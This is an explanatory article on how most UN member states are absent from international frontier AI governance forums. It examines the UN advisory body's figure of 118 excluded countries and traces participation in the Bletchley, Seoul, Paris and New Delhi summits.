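# Exclusion of most countries from frontier AI governance forums

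## The forums and what it means to take part in one

Frontier AI governance is the body of rules, standards and promises through which governments try to manage the most capable AI models. Much of it comes from international forums: standing organisations, negotiating processes and, since 2023, a series of summits. Most countries have taken little part in them. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were in none of them.

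The usual definition of frontier AI comes from the governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build such models, but the models can cause harm in any country. The Bletchley governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and a model built in one country could help someone break into a hospital's computers in another. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, a country with no frontier developer cannot regulate a model when it is created. Such a country may have some influence over how companies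 deploy the model if its market is large, but it has very little if its market is small. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that models trained on data from richer countries become the standard product everywhere else, whether or not they suit local needs.

### Four kinds of forum

*Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), a survey by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, counted more than 50 active international initiatives on AI, nearly a quarter of them from the UN system. For a government that wants to join, the useful way to sort them is by who controls admission.

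Some forums have a fixed membership. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In 2023 it ran the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Other countries can declare their support for the results, but the G7 has no procedure for applying to join.

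Other groups let outsiders join at least part of their work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to them without being members, according to Okolo and Raji. Adhering to the principles does not give these countries a member's vote in the OECD's other business.

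Some forums are invitation-only summits. The UK convened and chaired the first one on frontier AI, at Bletchley. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls the arrangement host-driven selection, meaning that the host country decides whom to invite. This makes a summit quick to organise and easy to reshape, but a country invited to one summit may not be invited to the next.

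Universal UN bodies, such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are open to every member state on formally equal terms. The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue in 2025, and it first met in July 2026. However, a state with the right to a seat may not send a delegation. All 193 member states belong to the UN Environment Assembly, but 26 of them had sent no information about who would represent them by the day before its December 2025 session closed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

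### From attending to setting the agenda

"Took part" can mean almost anything from a handshake to the authorship of a treaty. Velasco and colleagues separate two questions, who gets an invitation and who can help shape an agreement. A slightly finer scale is more useful, running from the weakest form of participation to the strongest:

1. **Attending.** A delegation is in the room, hears the discussion and may speak. The invitation may cover only some of the sessions.
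2. **Endorsing a finished text.** A government puts its name to a declaration, possibly one it had no hand in writing. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting.
3. **Joining as a member.** The government belongs to something that continues between meetings, with regular contact among officials and a share in the joint work.
4. **Drafting.** Its negotiators propose wording, and object to other people's, while the text is still open.
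5. **Setting the agenda.** It decides which subjects come up at all. A summit host has much of this power. The UK gave its summit to the safety of frontier models; France, hosting in 2025, added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture.

The order is rough, and a country can skip a step. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, but according to Okolo and Raji, none of the five had signed it by July 2025.

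Okolo and Raji think that only the upper steps of the scale amount to real inclusion. They object to inviting poorer countries only to the sidelines, or having them sign agreements that others have already drafted, and want those countries to have a significant part in drafting the texts from the start. This standard seems right, but it is hard to measure because governments publish the list of signatories and seldom publish who wrote which paragraph. Most counts of participation therefore rely on endorsements, which are near the bottom of the scale.

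### How far Kenya has got

Kenya illustrates these steps well because it has been more active than most countries but has still not reached the highest step in every forum.

Kenya endorsed the Bletchley summit's broad declaration on AI risk but was left out of its discussion with the companies whose models posed that risk. It was one of 28 countries at the summit, alongside the European Union. On the second day, a smaller group discussed the safety testing of new models with ten AI companies and company units, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not Kenya.

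A year later, in November 2024, Kenya became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced models, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported. The network has since changed its name, and Kenya was still a member when it met in Seoul in July 2026. By then the members had completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to show the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes three companion papers, written by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. Three papers are thin evidence, but they suggest that even within a group of ten, some members do more of the writing than others.

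Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, was one of six Africans on the 39-member UN advisory body that produced the figure of 118, according to Intermedia, a journal of media and telecoms policy. He served as an individual expert, so his seat did not make Kenya a member of any forum.

The best example of drafting comes from outside the frontier forums. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025, Kenya tabled a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. This put the subject on the agenda and let Kenya write the first draft, but did not give it control of the result. Armenia and the European Union co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it on 12 December. The Council of the European Union's *Assessment of UNEA-7* called the adopted version less ambitious than EU officials had hoped, but credited it with giving the UN Environment Programme a clear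 mandate. The United States, home to many of the companies concerned, then dissociated itself from every resolution of the session.

Kenya may yet do something similar on safety, helping to write a text as well as sign one. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with other countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom. The Kenyan effort focuses particularly on protecting children.

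Velasco and colleagues proposed a permanent core group for the summits that would choose the hosts and decide the agenda on advanced AI. They named 15 countries and the European Union as potential members, and their suggested criteria included national AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over the leading developers. Neither Kenya nor any other country in Africa or Latin America was among the 15. This was only a proposal, but it shows how easily a country can be a signatory and a member elsewhere and still be left out when members are chosen for their capability.

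### Voluntary texts and binding ones

Nearly everything these forums produce is voluntary. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". A government that endorses the declaration and then does nothing breaks a political promise but no law.

The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union and with a wider membership. A treaty of this kind binds only its parties, and countries usually join in two stages. Signing signals an intention to join, and ratifying, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, creates the legal duty once the treaty is in force. This treaty enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by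 Council of Europe member states. After that, countries from anywhere in the world become eligible to join. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, and Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21.

A country outside these forums seldom loses a legal right. No text agreed at Bletchley could legally bind Paraguay, for example. The disadvantages of absence are less formal, and some are easier to demonstrate than others.

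Influence is the clearest of them, because voluntary wording does not always stay voluntary. Legislation takes years, and in the meantime companies and officials use whatever guidance exists, which is why Global Partners Digital warned against underestimating non-binding codes. Velasco and colleagues note, for example, that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments that companies and governments had made at the summits. Binding law in one place can also spread to others. Okolo and Raji find that draft AI laws in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, and they worry that countries will adopt rules that fit neither their economies nor their capacity to enforce them. But countries choose whether to borrow a model law, and Brazil and Chile were both at Bletchley, so the resemblance is better evidence of the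 European market's influence than of any penalty for staying away from summits.

Exclusion has a more mixed effect on access to information. Anyone can read the guidance that the network of safety institutes publishes, but outsiders miss the earlier discussions, in which members compare their testing tools and talk through what went wrong when they tried to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). Missing these discussions would be a real loss for a government with its own testing laboratory, but a government without testing staff may already be unable to use all of the published guidance.

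Of the benefits of taking part, contacts are the hardest to value. The ten governments in the Bletchley session on safety testing met senior people from the main developers in person. A ministry that has never attended such a meeting may not know whom to call when a model causes trouble in its own country's banks or elections. A seat in a universal forum does not necessarily help, since a forum can be open to every state without including the companies.

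### The five UN regional groups

The United Nations' five regional groups are one way to sort the countries missing from these forums. The UN formed the groups to share out seats fairly in bodies too small to include every member. For example, the governing council of the UN Environment Programme had 58 elected seats spread across the regions until the General Assembly opened it to all members in December 2012.

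| Regional group | Member states | Some of its members |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Fiji |
| Eastern European | 23 | Poland, Ukraine, Russia |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | Brazil, Mexico, Jamaica |
| Western European and Others | 29 | France, Canada, Australia, Israel, United States |

These sizes add up to 193 only under two conventions, which the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* explains. Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific and Western groups but counts only towards the Western one in elections. The United States formally belongs to no group, but it observes the Western one and counts as a member of it in elections. Lists that treat either country differently show 55 members for Asia-Pacific or 28 for the Western group.

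The groups also negotiate. At the Environment Assembly in Nairobi, Eritrea spoke for the African states and Colombia for those of Latin America and the Caribbean, which gives a country with two or three delegates some voice in a hall of several thousand people. The groups are a poor guide to wealth or AI capability. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are in the same group as Tuvalu and Afghanistan, so a figure for "Asia-Pacific" can hide a wide gap between countries that sit in nearly every forum and those that sit in none.

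## How the UN advisory body found 118 countries outside

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, is the source of the figure of 118 and breaks it down by these five regional groups. The UN Secretary-General brought together the body's 39 experts in October 2023 to study the international governance of AI and recommend changes. The report is a majority consensus, so any member may disagree with parts of it.

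The experts counted countries to see how existing initiatives measured up to the principles for new global institutions in their interim report, the first of which was inclusive governance for the benefit of all. They then recommended new UN forums. A group that wants wider participation has some incentive to pick a sample in which participation looks narrow, so the sample deserves a close look. The experts named all seven initiatives and stated their counting rule, so anyone can redo the count. They also warned that their analysis would probably be out of date within months.

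### The sample and the rule

All seven initiatives come from outside the UN, and each includes governments from more than one region. The groups behind them include the G20 and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. GPAI brings governments and experts together for joint projects on applying AI.

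| Initiative in the sample | UN member states taking part | States that appear on no other list |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | 46 | 2 (Colombia, Egypt) |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | 19 | 2 (Russia, South Africa) |
| Council of Europe AI convention, drafting group (2022–24) | 56 | 16 |
| GPAI Ministerial Declaration (2022) | 28 | 1 (Senegal) |
| G7 Ministers' Statement (2023) | 7 | 0 |
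| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024) | 27 | 0 |
| **Total** | **211** | **21** |

Under the Advisory Body's rule, a country is a party to an initiative if its government endorsed the text. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union is not enough, so the EU's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration did not make Portugal a party to it. The Council of Europe treaty opened for signature only on 5 September 2024, the month the report appeared, so for that treaty the experts instead counted the governments that had sat in the drafting group.

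Most of the lists are easy to find. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists 46 countries that had adhered to the principles by December 2023, made up of the OECD's 38 members and eight others. The Council of Europe lists its 46 member states and 11 non-members as the drafters of the treaty. Excluding the Holy See, a non-member of the Council that is also not a UN member, leaves 56. GPAI's *Ministers' Declaration* (2022) does not list its signatories, but Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists the 28 member countries. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which the Advisory Body calls a declaration, opens with the names of its 27 countries. It is separate from the Seoul Declaration, which only ten countries and the EU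 signed.

The count depends slightly on the date of each list. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, names 42 governments that adopted the OECD principles in 2019. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine adopted them later. With only the original 42, the total would be 207 places, and Egypt would have been the 119th country outside. Senegal also joined late. GPAI's ministers welcomed it as a new member in the same declaration that the Advisory Body sampled.

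Several of these seven texts are closely related. The G20 principles were based on the OECD's and took much the same ideas to six more countries: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) require every applicant to endorse the OECD's principles, which the ministers reaffirmed in 2022. Bletchley and Seoul are successive meetings of one summit series. A government in the OECD's circle could therefore join several of these initiatives by agreeing to roughly the same thing, while a government outside it missed them all.

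### The 75 countries inside

The Advisory Body found that seven countries were in all seven initiatives, two were in six, five were in five, seven were in four, ten were in three, 23 were in two and 21 were in only one. In total, 75 countries were in at least one initiative, and the other 118, or 61 per cent of the UN's members, were in none.

Its chart names only the seven countries at the top. Comparing the seven lists identifies the other 68, and the resulting counts match the published figures at every level.

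| Initiatives | Number of countries | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| 6 | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| 5 | 5 | Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain |
| 4 | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| 3 | 10 | Belgium, Chile, Czechia, Denmark, Indonesia, New Zealand, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Sweden |
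| 2 | 23 | Austria, China, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Kenya, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Nigeria, Norway, Peru, Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, United Arab Emirates |
| 1 | 21 | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Colombia, Croatia, Cyprus, Egypt, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Monaco, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Russia, San Marino, Senegal, South Africa, Uruguay |

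Multiplying each level by its number of countries gives 49 + 12 + 25 + 28 + 30 + 46 + 21 = 211 places, which matches the sum of the seven lists. The seven countries at the top level hold 49 of those places, or 23 per cent, though they make up less than 4 per cent of the UN's membership. The other 68 included countries average 2.4 places each.

The finding that seven countries are in all seven initiatives, often quoted alongside the 118, is largely a result of which initiatives were counted. One is a G7 statement, and the G7 has seven member countries, so no other country could have been in all seven. Without that statement, the count would rise to nine, because Australia and Türkiye are in all six of the other initiatives.

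More surprisingly, China has only two places, from the G20 and Bletchley, the same number as Luxembourg and Malta. The Advisory Body itself remarked on the uneven representation "even of leading AI nations". The 75 countries inside are therefore not the same as the countries that build frontier AI, and most of them build none.

Sorted by region, the places are very unequal:

| Regional group | Member states | Places held, of 211 | States in none of the seven |
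|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 9 | 48 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 33 | 44 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 38 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 22 | 25 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 109 | 0 |
| **Total** | **193** | **211** | **118** |

Belarus is the only Eastern European country outside. Cyprus is among the ten Asia-Pacific countries inside, since it belongs to that group at the UN despite being in the European Union.

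The Advisory Body published regional figures only for the last of these columns, but Africa's position looks even worse when places are counted. The six African countries inside are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. None has more than two places, and together they hold nine, while Canada alone holds seven. The Western group holds more than half of all places, and each of its members has at least one.

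### How much depends on the sample

Sixteen countries count as included only because they sat in the Council of Europe's drafting group. They are the 21 countries in the bottom row of the table above, except Colombia, Egypt, Russia, Senegal and South Africa. Four of them, Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino, have fewer than 100,000 people each, while countries as large as Pakistan and Ethiopia are outside. Without the drafting group, the number of countries outside would rise from 118 to 134.

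Including the countries that helped draft the treaty is defensible, since Uruguay arguably took part more fully than a country that only endorsed a declaration. But the experts counted drafting for the treaty and endorsement for the declarations. If they had required signatures for the treaty too, only four of the 16 would have qualified that month, and the number of countries outside would have been 130. Finextra's *Governments sign up to Council of Europe AI framework convention* lists those four, Andorra, Georgia, Moldova and San Marino, among the first signatories.

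No other text in the sample makes nearly as much difference. Dropping either the OECD or the G20 principles would raise the figure to 120, and dropping GPAI would raise it to 119. Removing the G7 statement, Bletchley or Seoul on its own would not change it. Removing both Bletchley and Seoul would exclude five more countries: Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the six African countries included are therefore counted only because they were invited to two summits in a new series.

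#### Frontier AI alone

Counting only the texts that focus on frontier AI leaves far more than 118 countries outside. Several of the seven texts are about AI in general. The Council of Europe's treaty covers the use of AI by public bodies and private companies, and mostly exempts research and development, which produces frontier models. The OECD wrote its principles in 2019, though its ministers revised them in May 2024 with general-purpose models in mind. Only the summits, and to some extent the G7's work, were mainly about the most capable models.

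Together, the Bletchley and Seoul lists contain 30 countries, and the G7 adds nobody to them. On this stricter test 163 countries are outside, and the regional picture changes:

| Regional group | Outside all seven | Outside without the drafting group | Outside Bletchley, Seoul and the G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 48 of 54 | 48 | 51 |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 | 45 | 45 |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 | 11 | 22 |
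| Latin American and Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 26 | 30 |
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 | 4 | 15 |
| **Total** | **118** | **134** | **163** |

Eastern Europe goes from almost fully included to almost fully excluded, with only Ukraine still inside. Some of this is because the European Union attended both summits in its own right, and its places are not credited to its members. Crediting them would bring in 21 more countries and cut the 163 to 142. It seems fair to give a country like Estonia or Poland some credit for a delegation that acts partly on its behalf, though less than for a delegation of its own. The choice of test hardly matters for Africa, because the great majority of its countries are outside on all three.

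Ignoring EU membership does not change the total of 118, because all 27 EU countries sat in the Council of Europe's drafting group. Ignoring African Union membership does, because the African Union is now a member of the G20. If the experts had credited its members with the G20 principles, all 54 African states would have counted as inside and the total would have fallen to 70. That would have been generous, because the G20 adopted the principles four years before the African Union joined.

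#### Adding the UN's own texts

Including the UN's own general texts on AI, which the experts deliberately left out, changes the count of 118 the most. The UN system had produced three of these texts by September 2024. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, issued its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on cooperation to build countries' capacity in AI.

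All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly. If belonging to the body that adopted a text makes a country a party to it, counting either resolution alone would reduce the number of countries outside from 118 to zero. Counting UNESCO's Recommendation would have much the same effect, because UNESCO and the UN have almost the same members.

This does not show that the figure of 118 was an error. The Advisory Body acknowledged the omission by listing the three texts as exceptions to its claim that no initiative was truly global in reach, and it was asking how far governments had got in the forums outside the UN. A resolution also has no list of signatories, and a government that let one pass may have paid no attention to it, so a seat in the Assembly is weaker evidence of participation than an endorsement at Bletchley. Adding the two resolutions to the sample would still leave a gap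 of seven texts between the 118 countries and the G7, because each of the 118 would be a party to two of the nine texts and each G7 country to all nine.

The figure of 118 can mislead when people repeat it without saying that the count left out UN initiatives. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a China-based international organisation, describes the 118 countries as "completely absent" from seven major governance initiatives. That passage does not mention that all seven came from outside the UN, although the report discusses the UN's resolutions and UNESCO's Recommendation at some length elsewhere. A reader could easily conclude that 118 governments had never agreed to anything about AI.

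### What the number measures

The 118 countries are the UN member states whose governments, by September 2024, had neither endorsed any of six particular texts nor sat in the group that drafted a seventh. The number is a good measure of how far the membership of a set of influential forums overlapped, but it is less suited to the several other purposes people use it for.

The UN advisory body's count measures endorsement rather than attendance. The Australian Government counted 28 countries at the Seoul summit, but the ministerial statement lists 27, so at least one government took part without endorsing. New Zealand did not attend the Bletchley meeting but joined the declaration after the count, which would raise its total from three initiatives to four.

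The count also doesn't measure influence, because every place has the same weight. Colombia, a full member of the OECD, and Egypt, which adhered to the OECD principles from outside, each get one place for them. The host of Bletchley, who wrote the agenda, gets the same score for it as the guests. The Advisory Body did offer some indirect evidence on influence. It observed that the agendas of the major initiatives seldom included subjects of particular concern to certain regions, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict, and took this as a sign of under-representation. That is plausible, but a topic can also be missing because powerful participating countries disagree about it.

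The count deliberately excludes regional initiatives. By the time it was made, the African Union had published a continental AI strategy, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had issued a guide to AI governance and ethics, and governments in Latin America and the Caribbean had agreed a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago. The World Internet Conference lists these and several Arab documents as part of the same global effort. None of them counts here, but a Council of Europe treaty does, because Japan, Australia and several Latin American states helped draft it. The distinction makes sense for a study of forums that cross regions, but it means that a country like Ghana can work extensively on AI policy with its neighbours and still be counted as taking part in none.

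The figure of 118 does not show why each country is outside. The G7 was not open to new members, and a summit host may not have sent an invitation. But the OECD principles were open to non-members, and GPAI accepted applications from any country. Some of the 118 may have tried to join and failed, and these can fairly be called excluded. The term is doubtful for any that never asked.

### A second count

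Another count comes from Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a Beijing research group, which rates 40 countries on their readiness for AI risks. A World Internet Conference report cites the index as showing that only six of the 40 had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The report is hardly independent confirmation, since Zeng co-led it and several other contributors to the index helped write it.

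"Signed" is also slightly wrong, because one of the five items is the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which a country could attend but not sign. The other four are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and two documents on military AI from summits in 2023 and 2024. Only eight of the 40 countries attended the meeting, so at most eight could have scored five. The G7 statement limited the UN's count in the same way. If the meeting is left out, eight countries have all four remaining items, with Germany and the Netherlands joining the six.

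In the *Global Index for AI Safety* table, 15 countries have none of the five items. Thirteen of them are among the UN's 75, including Argentina, which is in four of the UN's seven initiatives, and Belgium, Denmark, Poland and Sweden, which are each in three. Two reasonable samples taken within six months of each other can therefore show the same country as well represented or entirely absent.

The index covers few of the countries that most concerned the Advisory Body. Of its 40 countries, only Malaysia and Thailand are among the 118, and only South Africa is African. Kenya was not assessed, though it would have had at least three of the five items (both summit texts and the network's first meeting), as many as Australia or Italy.

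## Who took part in the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits

Two of the seven texts in the Advisory Body's count, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, came from the AI summits. Two more summits followed, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The number of UN member states endorsing each summit's main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi, and all of the growth came after Seoul.

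Each host chose its own guests, and none of the four main texts explains how. The lists of names are therefore the best evidence of what the hosts were looking for. The attendance figures are less useful because it is often unclear whether they cover only governments or everyone who came.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended, and all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the total at about 150 representatives, including people from companies, universities and civil society.

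The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the opening day, lists the 28 countries that took part in the Bletchley summit. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile). Ukraine was the only member of the UN's Eastern European group. Nine countries came from the Asia-Pacific group and 13 from the Western European and Others group.

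In the same press release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described the guests as "the world's greatest AI powers". That fits the United States and China but not Rwanda or Chile, so capability cannot have been the only criterion. The UK seems to have started with the large economies and added a few countries from each region. Fifteen of the 19 countries in the G20 attended, all except Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. Only five of the 87 UN member states in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean attended, so regional balance was not the main criterion.

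China's invitation was the most disputed. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, publicly asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. According to the UK government's summary, many participants agreed that the risks of frontier AI required cooperation "beyond traditional groupings", including with governments that might have different interests. Participants may have been more likely to hold this view because they had agreed to attend a summit to which China was invited.

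China played a limited part in the Bletchley summit. It endorsed the declaration, but it is not among the ten countries named in the UK government's statement on the second day's safety-testing session, where governments met AI companies. Its position was therefore similar to Kenya's and Brazil's, although China is far more important in AI.

None of the guests could have changed the Bletchley Declaration much during the summit. The UK government published it on the first day, while its technology secretary was still describing the two days of discussion as about to begin. Officials must have settled the wording beforehand, and the list of endorsers doesn't show which countries had a say in it.

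The Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, to be led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel with representatives from the participating countries. A country not invited to the two-day meeting could therefore also miss a role in the later scientific work, though the ministers intended the report to be useful to outsiders as well.

The participants also discussed countries that were mostly absent. They noted that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still be affected by it. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI development work with African innovators and institutions.

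### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments at Bletchley had planned it as a "mini virtual summit" to keep the work going until France held the next full meeting. Its two sessions had very different guest lists, and confusing the two makes the summit look much more exclusive or much more open than it was.

The leaders met on 21 May. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) names ten countries and the European Union:

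- **Western European and Others:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States
- **Asia-Pacific:** Japan, Singapore and South Korea

These are the same ten countries that had taken part in the Bletchley session on safety testing. The summit series has thus had an inner group almost from the start, with no African, Latin American or Eastern European country in it. The group also mattered for later work. The Australian government's collection of texts from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) includes a statement of intent on AI safety science, which the leaders adopted along with the declaration. Velasco and colleagues list nine countries as members of the network of AI safety institutes, and all of them except Kenya had been in the Seoul leaders' session.

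Ministers from a wider group of countries met on 22 May. Their statement has 27 countries and the European Union behind it, and 25 of the 27 had been at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were the only newcomers, and both are members of the OECD. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are missing from this one. The regional split hardly changed:

- African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda again
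- Asia-Pacific: eight countries, down from nine because of China
- Eastern European: Ukraine again
- Latin American and Caribbean: Chile and Mexico
- Western European and Others: 13 countries, with New Zealand in Ireland's place

The co-hosts of the Seoul summit reused most of the Bletchley guest list, which makes sense for a quick follow-up meeting. The UK's choices in 2023 therefore still determined most of the membership in 2024, and a country that had missed Bletchley had little chance of attending Seoul.

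Attendance is harder to establish. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) reported that representatives of 19 countries attended the ministers' session, while 28 countries and international organisations adopted the statement. If both figures are right, some governments endorsed the statement without sending anyone to the session. The total of 28 is clearly the 27 countries plus the EU. The Australian Government's figure of 28 countries at the summit may well be the same total with the EU counted as a country. If so, it is not evidence that any government attended but declined to endorse the statement.

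### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organiser. It was much larger than the first two. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 90 countries there besides Australia (*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, 2025). The summit's statement refers to participants from over 100 countries, but these include companies, researchers and civil society, so the figure is not a count of governments.

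The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The version on the Canadian prime minister's website (AI Action Summit, 2025) has 60 signatories: 57 UN member states, the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the 57 states, seven are from the African group, 11 from the Asia-Pacific group, 14 from Eastern Europe, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 21 from the Western group.

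Other sources give different totals. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries, which is the same list with the Vatican included. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories altogether. The other four were probably late additions, because Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the second day that the French presidency had said more countries might still sign.

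The number of UN members endorsing the summit text more than doubled, from 27 at Seoul to 57 at Paris. Most of the increase came from EU members, only five of which had individually endorsed the Seoul text, while all 27 endorsed the Paris one. The EU's delegation had already represented the other 22 at the earlier summits. Outside the EU, the number of endorsing countries grew only from 22 to 30.

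Governments could have little time to approve such a text. EU member states, for example, had to agree before the EU could endorse the statement. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February, was extended twice and ended with unanimous approval on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. As at Bletchley, most of the diplomacy that mattered for the text was over before the delegations arrived.

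Africa's seven signatories were Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The African Union Commission, the African Union's executive arm, also signed. Its signature gave the other 47 African UN members a kind of indirect representation, but it is weaker evidence of a government's position than that government's signature would be.

#### Why the United States and United Kingdom did not sign

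The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but refused to sign its statement, so their absence from the list of signatories was not a result of exclusion.

The American government gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the statement, Reuters reported. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times. The statement called for AI to take account of "international frameworks for all", warned against market concentration and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance, all of which a government with that view might dislike. Such objections are a reasonable guess at the motive, but Vance's speech was not an official explanation of the refusal.

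The British government did explain its refusal. The prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that the UK would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, and that it would keep working with France. A government spokesperson quoted by HRD complained that the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance. If Vance's speech is a guide to American thinking, the United States refused the same text for nearly the opposite reason, because it feared too much governance.

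Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Seoul statement, are also missing from the Paris list. Their absence attracted far less attention, and it is unclear whether they refused to sign, stayed away or did not complete their approval in time. Brazil, China and Ireland, the three countries that had signed at Bletchley but did not endorse the Seoul statement, all signed in Paris.

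### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit, held in India from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in a developing country. Its main text, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, has more endorsers than any earlier summit text. News reports gave different totals, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit and some reports counted international organisations as countries.

| Total published | Countries | Organisations | Added since the previous total |
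|---|---|---|---|
| 88, on 21 February | 86 | EU and IFAD | |
| 89, in an early official list | 87 | EU and IFAD | Bangladesh |
| 91, on 24 February | 89 | EU and IFAD | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| 92, by the end of May | 90 | EU and IFAD | Colombia |

IFAD is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor rural areas. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the breakdown of the first total in remarks reported in the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The figures of 86 and 88 therefore describe the same list. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) named the three countries that raised the total to 91.

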